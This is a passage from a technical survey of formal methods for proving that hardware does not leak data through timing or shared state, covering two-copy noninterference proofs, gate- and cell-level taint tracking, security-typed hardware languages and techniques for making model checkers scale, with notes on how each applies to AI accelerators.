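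Deutschmann and colleagues developed UPEC-DIT, where DIT stands for data-independent timing. They call a module data-oblivious if the sequence of values on its control inputs uniquely determines the sequence on its control outputs. They divide the registers into control and data as well, and prove a property that spans a single tick. For any two states in an invariant set B and any two inputs,

equal control registers and equal control inputs ⇒ equal control registers after the tick and equal control outputs.

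B must include the reset states, and no tick may lead out of it. The data registers can hold any values. Deutschmann and colleagues prove that this one-tick property implies data-obliviousness over executions of unlimited length. The converse is false, because a data-oblivious design can violate the one-tick property in an unreachable state that B has not yet excluded.

The division into control and data comes out of the refinement loop described earlier, which begins with every register labelled as control. For the fixed-time dot-product unit the loop would take two rounds. In the first, the solver gives the copies different weights and the accumulators differ after one tick. The engineer marks acc as data and runs the check again, and now it holds. Three other outcomes are possible in a larger design:

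- The difference has reached a control output or a register that the engineer recognises as control, such as a pipeline's stall signal. The loop stops and returns the counterexample.
- The counterexample starts from an impossible state. The engineer adds an invariant, which the tool must prove along with everything else.
- It involves an operation that nobody expects to be data-oblivious, such as a branch. The engineer excludes that operation with an input constraint.

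After adding an invariant or a constraint, the engineer relabels all registers as control, because some flows seen earlier may no longer be possible. A final base proof checks that the control registers hold the same values in both copies after reset. If it fails, reset probably leaves one of them uninitialised, which may be an ordinary bug.

An engineer with some experience can finish the whole procedure for the SHA-512 circuit in under an hour. Deutschmann and colleagues also verified many designs with a simpler method that doesn't require sorting the registers. They started both copies with the same register values and unrolled for at least as long as the longest operation takes. Some of their results follow, with sizes in register bits.

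| Design | Size | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-512 circuit | 2,162 | Under 1 second | Timing independent of data |
| AES circuit (secworks) | 2,472 | 4 seconds | Timing independent of data |
| BasicRSA | 532 | Under 1 second | Timing depends on the key and other operands |
| Featherweight RISC-V arithmetic unit | 331 | Under 1 second | Only shifts depend on data |
| ZipCPU divider | 142 | 11 seconds | Finishes early when dividing by zero |
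| CVA6 processor | 682,849 | 1 hour 36 minutes per unrolled proof on average; 58 seconds for the one-tick proof | Division, branches and memory accesses depend on data |
| BOOM processor, integer pipeline | Over 500,000 for the whole processor | Over 20 hours for some unrolled proofs; 5 seconds for the one-tick proof | Arithmetic other than division is data-oblivious |

BOOM is the most impressive entry because it executes instructions out of order in a ten-stage pipeline, and the one-tick proof replaced runs of more than 20 hours. But the 5-second time covers only the last run, after the engineers had identified 31 data signals and excluded branches, division and misaligned memory accesses. They did not examine memory instructions.

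They also treated four components per copy, including the caches and the buffer that puts instructions back in order, as black boxes, meaning that the tool ignores their contents. This is safe if a component starts in the same state and receives the same inputs in both copies, because its outputs must then be equal, whatever it computes. The engineer therefore assumes equal outputs and has the tool check that the inputs never differ. If they do, the engineer has to include the component's contents in the model or verify the component separately. This technique brought the paired model of BOOM to about 47,000 bits. An AI accelerator's large buffers might be removable in the same way if only public data entered them. Because untrusted weights and activations constantly pass through them, the proof would have to let the buffers' data outputs differ and check only their control signals.

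### An integrity proof for a whole system-on-chip

UPEC-DIT checks whether data can influence the control logic of the circuit that processes it. In a system-on-chip, which combines processors, memories and specialised units on one chip, an untrusted unit may also disturb its neighbours through the wires they share. Mehmedagić, Fadiheh and colleagues (2023) apply the paired-circuit method to this problem in *Design of Access Control Mechanisms in Systems-on-Chip with Formal Integrity Guarantees*. To OpenTitan's Earl Grey, an open-source security chip, they added two units whose RTL they assumed was unknown and malicious. They also added access control to the chip's crossbar, the switch that carries requests between units.

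The source is everything the malicious units contain or send. The sink is the outputs of the trusted units, and the proof also tracks the internal registers of those units and of the crossbar. Both copies start with the same values in their trusted registers and the same permitted access settings. The tool holds the settings fixed in the first copy only, so if a malicious unit could change them, they would change in the second copy and the comparison would fail.

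The proof has a base part and a step part. In the base part, the tool records every trusted register that a difference can reach within k cycles, and increases k until no new register appears. It reports a violation if the difference reaches a trusted output or a register that trusted software uses directly, and only a warning if it reaches an internal register. The step part starts from a symbolic state in which the recorded registers may already differ, and checks whether one more cycle can spread the difference beyond them.

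The procedure found eight weaknesses. In one, requests from the trusted processor to slower devices shared a port with requests from the malicious unit, so the malicious unit could delay the processor by a cycle or more, and the difference reached the program counter. The designers had to build a second port because giving trusted requests priority did not help when untrusted requests were already ahead of them in the queue. A malicious unit could also block a trusted device indefinitely by not accepting a reply.

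Another weakness was already in OpenTitan's own RTL. The crossbar counts each controller's outstanding requests. A malicious device could send an unrequested reply, which made the counter drop below zero and wrap around to a large value. The controller then could not communicate with the rest of the chip until a reset. Mehmedagić and colleagues reproduced the attack in simulation, and the OpenTitan team acknowledged the weakness as a security risk.

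The work took about three person-months, including the design of the access control, and 19 passes through the procedure. For the slowest of the four sources in the final design, the tool needed just over 11 hours and about 25 gigabytes of memory. The fastest took 3 seconds. The chip has almost 14 million bits of state, but black boxes removed most of them, so the proof effectively covers the crossbar and the few units next to it. Since AI chips also connect their engines through shared switches and queues, this seems the most transferable of the published results, although nobody in this study tried it on an AI chip. Such a proof would show that one unit cannot disturb another, but not whether data can alter the control flow of the unit that processes them.

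### What the previous user left behind

Accelerators often serve one user after another. Orenes-Vera and colleagues built AutoCC to check whether one user's work can affect what the next user sees. Its two copies of the circuit start from the same reset state, then represent two possible histories by receiving entirely different inputs, including instructions, for any number of cycles. When the user changes, the operating system restores the registers that software can see, and the hardware clears whatever it is designed to clear. After that, both copies receive the same inputs, and their outputs must agree in every cycle, because any difference would come from something that survived the switch.

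AutoCC generates the paired circuit and its properties from the RTL in under a second. Engineers then refine the setup as they find counterexamples, mainly by stating which registers the operating system restores. The standard setup assumes that clearing ends in the same cycle in both copies, so it misses any message the first user could send by influencing how long clearing takes. To catch this, engineers have to align the copies at the start of clearing instead.

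One tested design was MAPLE, an open-source accelerator that fetches data from memory. Its cleanup operation did not reset the register that holds an array's base address. The first user's program could add a scaled secret byte to that address. The second user could then read element 0 of an array whose elements each hold their own index, and would receive the secret byte. In a simulation of the complete chip, this could transfer a 32-bit secret in under 6,000 clock cycles. The engines that move tensors in an AI chip also use stored addresses, so they are worth checking for the same mistake.

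AutoCC also found three problems in the CVA6 processor's most thorough clearing mechanism, which was meant to leave nothing behind. The search took up to six hours, and the counterexamples were up to 80 cycles long, far longer than most hand-written tests would find.

Proofs were harder to obtain than counterexamples. For the small Vscale processor, the tool covered 21 cycles before reaching its 24-hour limit. Orenes-Vera and colleagues believe a longer run would find nothing more, because the processor has no caches and the last counterexample took 9 cycles, but they have not proved this. They did get a full proof for an AES circuit with 40 pipeline stages, in 5 hours. That proof requires all of the first user's requests to finish before the second user starts, which the operating system must enforce because the circuit cannot.

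### Precision and its price

A two-copy check that starts from reset raises no false alarms from overestimating how data spread, because each counterexample is a pair of executions that the RTL can produce under the stated assumptions. Barthe and colleagues contrast this with methods that label variables as secret or public, which reject a program that writes a secret to its output and immediately overwrites it with zero, even though the final output reveals nothing. Similarly, if a circuit computed its busy signal as the exclusive-or of a weight bit with itself, the result would be 0 in both copies and the check would pass. False alarms return when the engineer starts from a symbolic state, or isolates a module and lets the solver choose inputs that the rest of the chip would never send.

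Using two copies of the circuit doubles the number of registers, which squares the number of possible states. The larger difficulty is usually finding the relations between the copies that the proof needs. For the dot-product unit, only one equality was missing, and it was easy to guess. A real design may need hundreds of equalities, some of which hold only under certain conditions, such as while a request is valid.

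The right relations can make a proof much faster. Kıcı and colleagues verified an AES-256 circuit built from 789 instances of ten kinds of module. Copying each module's code into every place that used it expanded the code from 856 lines to 135,194, and the proof took more than six hours. When their tool instead derived one short fact per module, roughly that its outputs have secret-independent timing if its inputs do, the proof took 3 seconds. *SecIC3*, *Guarded Equivalence Predicates for Scalable Formal Hardware Information-Flow Verification* (2026), Dai and colleagues, and *FastPath* aim to find such relations or reduce the work they cause.

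## Proving it by tracking taint through the circuit

Taint logic checks noninterference with a single copy of the design. Each signal gets a taint bit, which is 1 if the source may have influenced the signal's current value and 0 if it cannot have. Extra gates compute the taint bits alongside the ordinary values. The engineer sets the taint of every source input to 1 and of every other input to 0, then checks whether a sink's taint bit can become 1. If it can't, the source never affects the sink.

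*Hardware Information Flow Tracking* (Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner, 2020) traces the idea to Denning's work on software in the 1970s. Denning gave each stored object a security class and computed the class of a result by combining the classes of its inputs. With only two classes, tainted and clean, combining them is a logical OR, so a result is tainted if any of its inputs is.

### Rules for gates and multiplexers

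For an AND gate y = a ∧ b, the OR rule is y_t = a_t ∨ b_t, where the subscript t denotes a taint bit. This rule is safe but crude. If b is clean and equal to 0, the output is 0 whatever a is, so a tainted a has no influence on it. The exact rule uses the values as well as the taints:

y_t = (a_t ∧ b) ∨ (b_t ∧ a) ∨ (a_t ∧ b_t)

Two values and two taint bits make 16 combinations, four for each row of this table:

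| Tainted inputs | Exact rule taints the output | Crude rule taints the output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Never | Never |
| Only a | When b is 1 (2 of 4) | Always (4 of 4) |
| Only b | When a is 1 (2 of 4) | Always (4 of 4) |
| Both | Always (4 of 4) | Always (4 of 4) |
| Total | 8 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

An OR gate works the same way with the values reversed, so a clean 1 blocks the other input. The crude rule is already exact for an exclusive-or gate, since flipping one input always flips the output. An inverter passes its input's taint through, and a register passes it on at the next clock tick.

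Control decisions mostly go through multiplexers, because synthesis tools turn each "if" in the RTL into one. Let y equal b when the select line s is 1, and a when s is 0. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* gives the exact rule for one bit as

y_t = (s ? b_t : a_t) ∨ (s_t ∧ (a_t ∨ b_t ∨ (a ⊕ b)))

where "s ? b_t : a_t" means b_t if s is 1 and a_t otherwise, and ⊕ is exclusive-or. The part before the first ∨ passes on the taint of the selected input and ignores the other one. The rest applies when the select line itself is tainted. In that case the output is tainted if either input is tainted or if the two inputs differ. A tainted select line that chooses between the constants 0 and 1 therefore produces a tainted output, although no tainted data entered through the data inputs. This is how taint logic catches implicit flows.

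Under these rules, whether an output is tainted never depends on the value of a tainted signal. Where a formula uses such a value, the output is tainted whatever the value is. The taint bits are therefore the same for all source data, which will matter for testing.

### The example unit

In the fixed-time dot-product unit, the weights and activations are tainted from the start, and the multiplier and adder carry their taint into the accumulator. The taint stops there because index, busy and done depend only on clean signals. When the host starts the next operation, a multiplexer with a clean select line loads 0 into the accumulator, which clears its taint until new products arrive. The crude rule would leave the accumulator tainted forever, because its old contents are still an input to that multiplexer.

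The skipping unit chooses the next index by testing whether the next weight is zero. With the counter at 0, the test on the second weight drives a multiplexer that selects either 1 or a later position. The select line is tainted and the choices differ, so index is tainted by cycle 2. The comparison that detects the last element then passes the taint to busy and done.

The same thing happens with weights (3, 1, 5, 2), for which the skipping unit takes four cycles, the same as the fixed-time one. An ordinary recording of that run would look harmless. The taint bits expose the leak because they also account for how other weights could have changed the timing.

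For the fixed-time unit, even the crude rule gives the right answer, since no path leads from the weights to the counter. But suppose a chip offers both behaviors and trusted software selects one with a configuration bit called skip. A path now leads from the weights to the counter through a multiplexer that skip controls. When skip is clean and equal to 0, the exact rule blocks the taint and the counter stays clean. The crude rule taints the counter in both modes, so it can't verify the safe one. Ibex is a real design of this type, with a data-independent timing mode.

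### False alarms

Exact rules for every gate don't guarantee an exact result for the whole circuit. A circuit that computes busy as x ⊕ x, where x is one bit of a weight, passes a two-copy check because busy is always 0. It fails taint tracking because the XOR rule computes the taint of busy as x_t ∨ x_t, which is 1 since x is tainted. The rule uses only the two taint bits, so it can't take into account that both inputs are the same signal. Engineers call this pattern, in which a signal splits and its branches later meet again, reconvergence.

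Reconvergence is common in ordinary logic. A multiplexer built from gates computes

y = (s ∧ b) ∨ (¬s ∧ a)

Let a and b both be clean and equal to 1, and let s be tainted. The output is 1 whatever s is, but both AND gates have tainted outputs, so the OR gate's output is marked tainted too. The multiplexer rule above correctly marks the output clean, because a ⊕ b is 0. Treating the multiplexer as one block is therefore more precise than treating it as four gates.

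In principle, an engineer could eliminate all false alarms by treating the entire circuit as a single block. But deriving the exact rule for that block means solving the original noninterference problem. Hu and colleagues report a proof that generating exact taint logic is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every circuit. Practical tools allow some false alarms to keep the logic to a manageable size.

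Coarse taint bits are another cause. Many tools use one bit for a whole word and taint the word if any part of it is tainted. If a register holds an operation code in its upper half and an untrusted number in its lower half, the operation code looks tainted too. Accelerators with packed instruction or descriptor words could easily have this problem.

### How finely to track

According to AcaWiki's summary of *Complete information flow tracking from the gates up*, gate-level information flow tracking (GLIFT), from 2009, adds a shadow gate for each real one. Gates contain no "if" statements, so the same few rules cover explicit, implicit and timing flows, but the number of gates is a drawback. In *基于信息流分析的RISC-V幽灵漏洞检测方法*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine GLIFT with formal verification to look for Spectre flaws in RISC-V processors. These flaws leak data through instructions that a processor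 executes on a guess and then discards.

Ardeshiricham, Hu and colleagues moved the analysis up to RTL in 2017. Their tool, RTLIFT, rewrites nested conditions as networks of multiplexers and attaches a taint-tracking rule to each operator. *Register Transfer Level Information Flow Tracking for Provably Secure Hardware Design* reports that verification ran more than five times as fast as at gate level. A later tool, Clepsydra, adds a separate label for timing. With a single taint bit, a divider's quotient is tainted whether or not the division time varies, because the quotient depends on the operands. Clepsydra applies its timing label when a tainted condition decides whether a register updates, so a divider that always takes the same time passes the timing check.

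In *CellIFT*, Solt, Gras and Razavi (2022) tracked taint at the level of cells, the operators that synthesis tools already work with, such as adders, comparators and multiplexers. They used the tool to find Spectre-type leaks and design flaws that span a whole system-on-chip. CIRCT, an open-source hardware compiler, now includes a CellIFT pass that pairs every N-bit value with an N-bit taint value. This precision adds substantial overhead on large designs. CellIFT makes Mega-BOOM, the largest version of the BOOM processor, with about 136,000 cells, 5.81 times as large and 144 times as slow to simulate.

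All three tools apply one level of detail to the whole design. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Compass*, vary it from place to place, and describe the options along three dimensions:

- the unit that has a rule: a gate, a cell or a whole module
- what one taint bit covers: a single bit, a word or a group of registers
- how many of the input values the rule takes into account: none, some or all

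Mixing coarse and fine taint tracking makes sense because some modules need less precision than others. If a processor's defence works, no secret ever reaches the branch predictor, so one taint bit for the entire module is enough, and that bit will be set if the defence fails. The reorder buffer, which holds instructions in flight, stores secret and public fields side by side, so a single bit would raise false alarms. Even with only three options per gate, the Rocket processor's 193,000 gates allow 3^193,000 combinations, which is too many to try.

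Compass starts with very coarse tracking and uses a model checker to look for a tainted sink. If the counterexample is a false alarm, the tool traces the taint backwards to the place where the imprecision entered. The user then tries more precise options for that place in a fixed order and runs the check again. For Sodor, a small teaching processor, the time for a complete proof dropped from hours to 5.2 minutes, including the refinement. For Rocket, the older scheme had covered 41 cycles after seven days, while Compass reached 159 cycles in 25.3 hours. The Rocket result is still bounded, so it doesn't rule out taint reaching a sink after cycle 159.

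*Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking*, from September 2026, automates the step that Compass leaves to the user. Its tool, CEGAR-T, starts with the crude rule everywhere. After each false alarm, a solver selects the smallest set of cells to refine and adds only the precision needed to remove that alarm. If an AND gate has raised false alarms only when b was the tainted input, its refined rule is a_t ∨ (a ∧ b_t). This rule taints the output in 10 of the 16 combinations, halfway between the crude and exact rules.

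The evaluation ran random constant-time instructions on six RISC-V cores. The figures are geometric means relative to the original designs.

| Taint logic | Number of cells | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|
| Crude rules, with every alarm checked | Not given | 67.17× |
| CellIFT, one taint bit per bit | 5.64× | 34.65× |
| CellIFT rules, one taint bit per word | 4.99× | 6.16× |
| CEGAR-T | 1.42× | 1.79× |

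The crude rules were the slowest option, because checking false alarms took over 70 percent of the running time. A little extra precision was enough to avoid this. On Mega-BOOM, CEGAR-T refined 751 cells, about half a percent of the total. On the smallest BOOM core, nearly all the refined cells were multiplexers. The refined logic raised at most two false alarms per core in 200,000 tests, and the exact cell rules raised none, so reconvergence caused no false alarms in these designs. It may cause them in other designs, and *Advancing Hardware Information Flow Tracking* (2026), a Princeton thesis, adapts the refinement process to handle it.

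*HybriDIFT* points out that tracking taint precisely through deep memories adds a lot of overhead, and that tools at the gate or cell level can't exploit a memory's structure. A bit-level scheme would add a taint bit for every bit of on-chip memory in Google's first TPU. However, a buffer that holds only weights and activations is entirely untrusted, so one permanent taint bit could represent all of it. This would be the reverse of the branch-predictor shortcut. A single bit wouldn't work if the same memory also held instructions or trusted index values, because it would taint those as well. The engineer would then have to give the trusted region its own taint bit and prove that nothing untrusted can write there.

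### Proofs, tests and run-time checks

The same taint logic can support a proof, a test or a safeguard in the finished chip. For a proof, the engineer gives a model checker the instrumented design and the property "the taint of index, busy and done is 0 in every cycle". This property concerns a single execution, so the usual model-checking algorithms apply. In the fixed-time unit, the three taint bits are 0 at reset and every tick keeps them at 0, so the property is an inductive invariant without strengthening.

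A taint proof often needs simpler facts than a two-copy proof. IC3 needs 2n or more exclusions to establish that two n-bit counters are equal, but if the counter has a single taint bit, IC3 has to learn only that this bit is never 1, however wide the counter is. Giving every bit its own taint bit adds as many registers as a second copy would, so much of the advantage comes from tracking taint coarsely where precision isn't needed.

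*Crafting a Usable Microkernel, Processor, and I/O System* (Tiwari, Oberg and colleagues, 2011) describes a different way to obtain a proof, which is to simulate the design with three values: 0, 1 and *, which stands for "unknown". A clean 0 ANDed with a tainted * gives a clean 0, and a clean 1 ANDed with it gives a tainted *. Because * covers both possibilities, one analysis covers every program an untrusted user might load. The team used this method to verify a pipelined processor together with its microkernel, the small trusted core of an operating system, and its input and output circuits. The system had about 50,000 gates, and they gave concrete values to only 3,264 bits of its 133 kilobytes of state.

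The proof worked because the hardware was designed for it. For example, a trusted register records which user's partition is active, and its bits mask the cache address so that an untrusted program can reach only its own part of the cache. The exact AND rule marks the masked bits as untainted. With the crude rule, the tainted address would have appeared to affect the whole cache.

Simulation with taint logic is only a test, but one run can cover every value of the source data. If the sink stays clean throughout the run, different source data could not have changed it, provided the other inputs and the starting state are the same. Four simulated runs of the fixed-time unit, one for each length, therefore cover a single operation with all possible weights and activations. They don't cover repeated operations or unusual start signals, which a model checker would include.

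This could be valuable for AI chips because a compiled model often runs a fixed sequence of instructions, so one simulation with tainted data could in principle cover every prompt and every set of weights for that program. The result would hold only if everything else that reaches the chip, including the timing of its memory, stayed the same. RTL simulation is also far slower than a real chip, so only short pieces of a workload would be practical. The evaluations of Compass and CEGAR-T used processors, so they don't show how well this would work on an accelerator.

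Companies already sell tools for this kind of testing. Hu and colleagues describe Radix-S, which adds taint logic to ordinary simulation, and Radix-M, which runs that logic on servers built from reprogrammable chips. They say these servers run more than ten times as fast as software simulation. In one of their examples, an encryption circuit has a hidden leak from its key to an output wire. The taint bit shows when the key influences the wire, even while the wire carries a steady 0 and looks idle.

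Designers can also leave the tracking logic in the chip, where it checks real workloads and can block a forbidden flow. Tiwari and colleagues put the extra hardware for shadowing every gate at up to three times the original logic. Run-time tracking detects only flows that occur in actual use, so it can stop an untrusted value from reaching an address register but cannot show in advance that the attempt will never happen. If the chip halts whenever it detects a violation, an attacker who can cause one can also interrupt other people's work.

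### Security labels in the design language

With a security-typed hardware language, designers write the labels into the RTL and a compiler checks them. In the dot-product unit, the designer would declare the weights untrusted and index trusted. The compiler would then reject any assignment from a weight to index, and any assignment to index inside a condition that depends on a weight. The skipping unit would fail to compile, and the error message would identify the line responsible. Like other taint methods, type checking is conservative, so the compiler would generally reject x ⊕ x as well.

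Fixed labels are awkward when users share hardware. Caisson, an early language of this kind, required designers to partition or even duplicate shared resources. Its successor, Sapper, inserts run-time checks instead. SecVerilog and ChiselFlow let the label of one signal depend on the value of another, so a port can be trusted in one cycle and untrusted in the next. *SecChisel Framework for Security Verification of Secure Processor Architectures* (Deng, Gümüşoğlu and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar approach that passes the label checks to a solver. The labels add nothing to the finished hardware. Checking encryption and hashing accelerators took 21 minutes on average and caught the leaks the team had planted.

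Jiang and colleagues applied this to a complete design, an AES encryption accelerator written in ChiselFlow. The accelerator can accept a new block of data every cycle and takes 30 cycles to process each one, so data from several users are in the pipeline at once. The designer declares the valid signal public. To enforce the ban on key-dependent timing, the compiler infers the signal's label from the logic that drives it and reports an error if that label is secret.

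Stalls caused a less obvious leak. When one user's request waited for memory, the whole pipeline stopped and other users' results arrived late, so those users could infer something about the first user's activity. Jiang and colleagues now let a request stall the pipeline only if no stage holds data with a lower confidentiality level than the request. When a stall is forbidden and the receiver isn't ready, the results wait in an extra buffer. AI accelerators that process several customers' data in one pipeline could leak in the same way.

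Each pipeline stage also carries an 8-bit tag that moves with the data and identifies its owner. The compiler proves at design time that the tags always match the data, and the hardware uses them while it runs. Jiang and colleagues added all this protection by changing about 70 lines of code. On a reprogrammable chip, the protected version used 5.6 percent more logic, 6.6 percent more registers and 10 percent more memory blocks, at the same 400 MHz clock speed. This overhead is far smaller than that of shadowing every gate, because one tag covers a whole pipeline stage.

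### Taint logic or two copies

A model checker's proof that the sink is never tainted is as strong as a two-copy proof of the same claim. But a tainted sink is weaker evidence than a two-copy counterexample, because it comes with only one execution in which influence seemed possible. An engineer still has to check whether a second execution with different data behaves differently.

CEGAR-T combines the two methods. It first replays the suspicious run with exact cell rules, which quickly clears up most false alarms. If the sink is still tainted, the tool builds two copies of the circuit and fixes one to the recorded run. A solver then either finds source data for the other copy that change the sink or proves that the alarm was false. Fixing one copy makes this check much easier than a general two-copy proof.

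Permitted flows are easier to express precisely in a two-copy proof than in taint logic. In taint logic, the engineer permits a flow by clearing the taint on a signal. For the skipping unit, the engineer could clear it on the output of the zero tests, which leaves index and done untainted. The proof then shows that the weights affect control only through the pattern of zeros. An operator who wants to reveal only the number of non-zero weights can't express this by clearing a taint bit, because no signal in the unit holds that number. A two-copy proof can express it with one extra condition, that both copies have the same number of non-zero weights.

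A clean result can also be wrong if the tool missed a path. Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2018), in *When a Patch is Not Enough*, planted more than 30 realistic bugs in two open-source processor designs and tested them with industry-standard verification tools. The tools missed some bugs because they treated modules as black boxes, or mishandled timing flows or state outside registers. For any module that the taint logic leaves out, the safe rule is to taint all of its outputs as soon as any input is tainted, and to keep them tainted, since the module may have stored the data.

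## Getting the proof to finish and checking that it is not empty

A model checker can run for days on a two-copy circuit without finding a proof or a counterexample, and the size of the design is often not the reason. *SecIC3* completes the proof for a secure enclave with nearly 1.2 million gates in 1.9 seconds, but on a floating-point multiplier with about 18,000 gates it gets only as far as cycle 15 in an hour.

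Dai and colleagues identify two barriers behind such cases. The first is arithmetic that the solver has to work through bit by bit. A proof about control can usually ignore arithmetic, as it did for the dot-product unit, unless control depends on a computed number, for example in a divider that stops once its answer is accurate enough. The second is a lack of facts relating the two copies, such as index₁ = index₂.

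In *Interplay of Efficient Model Checking and Secure Processor Design*, Dong, Wang and colleagues ran the open-source model checker rIC3 for an hour on SmallBOOM, a small version of the BOOM processor, to see where the time goes. They sorted the candidate facts it produced and found that over 70 percent described the workings of a single copy, such as which entries of the reorder buffer were valid. Most of these did not help show that the two copies agree.

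### Doing the cheap analysis first

Tracing the wires can shrink the problem before any solver runs. In *Property Specific Information Flow Analysis for Hardware Security Verification* (2018), Hu, Ardeshiricham and colleagues searched forward from the source and backward from the sink. Logic that the backward search never reaches cannot affect the sink, so the engineer can delete it. If the forward search never reaches the sink, the claim holds without further proof. This proves the claim for the fixed-time dot-product unit, where the weights lead only to the multiplier, the adder and the accumulator. It can't prove the claim for the unit with a configuration bit called skip, because wires connect the weights to the counter even when the bit disables that path.

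*FastPath* (2025), by Deutschmann and colleagues, starts with a search of this kind and adds two more stages. The second stage simulates the design with taint logic, and the third is a UPEC-DIT proof. To automate most of the register sorting that UPEC-DIT leaves to the engineer, FastPath treats every register that became tainted in simulation as data. Call the remaining registers Z′. The solver then checks one property:

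equal values in Z′ ⇒ equal values in Z′ after the tick, and equal control outputs throughout.

The simulation doesn't have to be thorough, because a flow it misses produces a counterexample in the proof. On the cv32e40s processor, a basic set of tests found 16 of the 17 registers and other state signals that data could reach. The last one was inside the multiplier, and only instructions that return the upper half of a product tainted it. On BOOM, simulation found 163 of 177.

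The table gives the number of items an engineer had to inspect, including signals and any constraints or invariants that had to be written.

| Design | Stage that settled it | Inspections, UPEC-DIT alone | Inspections, FastPath |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-512 circuit | Path search | 33 | 0 |
| AES circuit (opencores) | Path search | 19 | 0 |
| AES circuit (secworks) | Path search | 11 | 0 |
| ZipCPU divider | Simulation, which found leaks | 9 | 1 |
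| CVA6 divider, hardened version | Proof | 12 | 3 |
| Featherweight RISC-V arithmetic unit | Proof | 9 | 4 |
| cv32e40s processor | Proof | 30 | 19 |
| BOOM processor | Proof | 185 | 24 |

The reduction in inspections ranges from 36 to 100 percent. The number of inspections is a useful measure because this manual work can take weeks or months on such designs. By comparison, a simulation took one or two minutes, and each check of the property took under 10 seconds after a setup of at most five minutes.

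The cv32e40s processor benefited least because its datapath is small and its control logic is intertwined with security features. FastPath also found the previously unknown operand leak described earlier in this processor, and Deutschmann and colleagues helped the developers fix it. AI accelerators have large datapaths, so they may benefit as much as BOOM did, but nobody has yet published a test of this.

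### Supplying facts that relate the two copies

To avoid proving equalities bit by bit, SecIC3 adds one extra bit for each pair of registers, which is 1 when they differ. IC3 can then prove two registers equal with a single exclusion, by showing that this bit is never 1, however wide the registers are. Standard IC3 often misses this exclusion, so SecIC3 looks for exclusions in which a bit is 1 in one copy and 0 in the other, replaces those two values with the new bit, and uses the solver to check whether the broader exclusion is still valid.

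The tool also exploits symmetry. Because the copies are identical, swapping them turns any reachable state into another reachable state. If IC3 has excluded states where index₁ = 3 and index₂ = 1, it can exclude states where index₁ = 1 and index₂ = 3 without another query.

*SecIC3* proved eight designs, running between 2 and 49.3 times as fast as the better of two standard model checkers, and 16.5 times as fast on average. The extra bits can also slow a proof. With ABC, one of the two checkers, the proof for the benchmark's cache took 1,419 seconds without them, but timed out after an hour under two of the three replacement rules. With the symmetry technique also on, the proofs under those two rules took 162 and 221 seconds. No configuration proved the floating-point multiplier or divider.

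Some equalities hold only part of the time. Suppose a queue has an address register that matters while its valid bit is 1 and contains leftover data otherwise. The statement address₁ = address₂ is then false in some cycles, even if nothing leaks. The proof needs a weaker fact:

valid = 1 ⇒ address₁ = address₂.

*Guarded Equivalence Predicates for Scalable Formal Hardware Information-Flow Verification*, from June 2026, adds facts of this form to IC3. For a condition g and a register X, the tool uses IC3 to try to exclude every state in which g holds and X₁ ≠ X₂. If IC3 can't do this, the tool drops the candidate, so it never assumes a false one.

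The conditions come from failed induction steps. Each failure gives a partial description of a state in which some registers disagree, and the tool uses the remaining bits as a condition. If one failure shows only part of the condition, the tool collects many failures, picks the K state bits that appear most often in them, and tries all 2^K combinations of their values.

This method proved the floating-point divider in 34 seconds, whereas the SecIC3 techniques timed out after 30 minutes on the same machine. It also proved a second design that had timed out, but the researchers had built that design to exhibit conditional equalities. The best speedup on the other designs was 10.8 times. For the Rocket processor with rIC3, however, the proof time rose from 5.4 seconds to at least 123 seconds. No method could prove the floating-point multiplier, probably because of its arithmetic.

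Another approach is to learn the whole invariant from examples. *CONJUNCT* (Dinesh, Parthasarathy and Fletcher, 2024) does this to find which processor instructions are safe to run on secret data, in any combination and for any length of time. The tool, ConjunCT, first runs pairs of executions for a few cycles, starting each pair from arbitrary states that differ only in the secrets. These runs expose many unsafe instructions and provide examples of states that look safe.

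The tool then collects every equality between the copies that holds in all the examples, and uses a solver to check whether together they form an inductive invariant. If they don't, it uses the solver's counterexample to add conditional facts. For Rocket, one such fact is that an operand register in the execute stage may differ between the copies only while the control signal for a branch is 0.

| Processor | Annotations by engineers | Facts in the first invariant | Time to find it | Facts after minimisation |
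|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Scale | 3 | 1,156 | 10 minutes | 68 |
| Ibex | 7 | 812 | 4 minutes | 84 |
| Rocket | 8 | 3,232 | 7 hours | 851 |

An invariant can also explain why a result holds. ConjunCT classified division on Rocket as safe, but the invariant restricted three registers in the divider. Dinesh and colleagues found that the divider always runs for eight cycles, which is enough for any 32-bit division but would not hide the timing of a longer one. The result therefore applies to the 32-bit configuration they tested.

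*Scalable Verification With Applications to Hardware Security* describes a successor, VeloCT, which extends this kind of learning to BOOM. Both tools build invariants from a fixed set of templates, so they fail if no suitable invariant fits those templates, even if the claim is true.

### Replacing large blocks with summaries

Other methods remove the difficult logic from the proof. A long-established technique replaces an arithmetic block with an uninterpreted function, which is constrained only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. This suits blocks without memory, such as an adder, whereas the output of a queue or reorder buffer also depends on earlier inputs.

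Dong and colleagues extend the idea to blocks with memory by adding one bit that records whether the two copies of a block have had the same inputs so far:

same(0) = 1

same(t + 1) = same(t) ∧ (inputs₁(t) = inputs₂(t))

If "same" is 1 and the current inputs match, the two outputs must be equal. Otherwise they can be anything. The "same" bit replaces all the registers in both copies of the block. This replacement is always safe, for the same reason that the black boxes in the UPEC-DIT proof of BOOM are safe.

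This summary is too weak for a block that processes untrusted data, because the bit becomes 0 as soon as the operands differ, and from then on even the finish signals could differ. The engineer can use a stronger summary in which the finish signal depends only on selected inputs, which for the fixed-time dot-product unit would be reset, start and length. The skipping unit does not behave this way, so the engineer must separately prove that each real block conforms to its stronger summary. Each of these proofs covers one block, so they can run in parallel. Once an engineer has proved a compute block, its summary can replace it in the proof of a larger design.

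Dong and colleagues tested the summaries on BOOM by trying to prove that a program made up only of safe instructions does not leak register contents through timing. Without summaries, the model checker had produced no result for SmallBOOM after 24 hours. With them, it took 30 seconds, and MegaBOOM, the largest version, took about 15 minutes on 11 processor cores. VeloCT had needed over three hours and 160 cores for MegaBOOM. Of the 42 summaries, 32 were of the type that is always safe and 10 needed a separate proof.

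One of those separate proofs, for the floating-point pipeline, timed out. The pipeline has about 120,000 gates and 13,000 registers. After the team also summarised the blocks inside it, the proof took 2.1 seconds.

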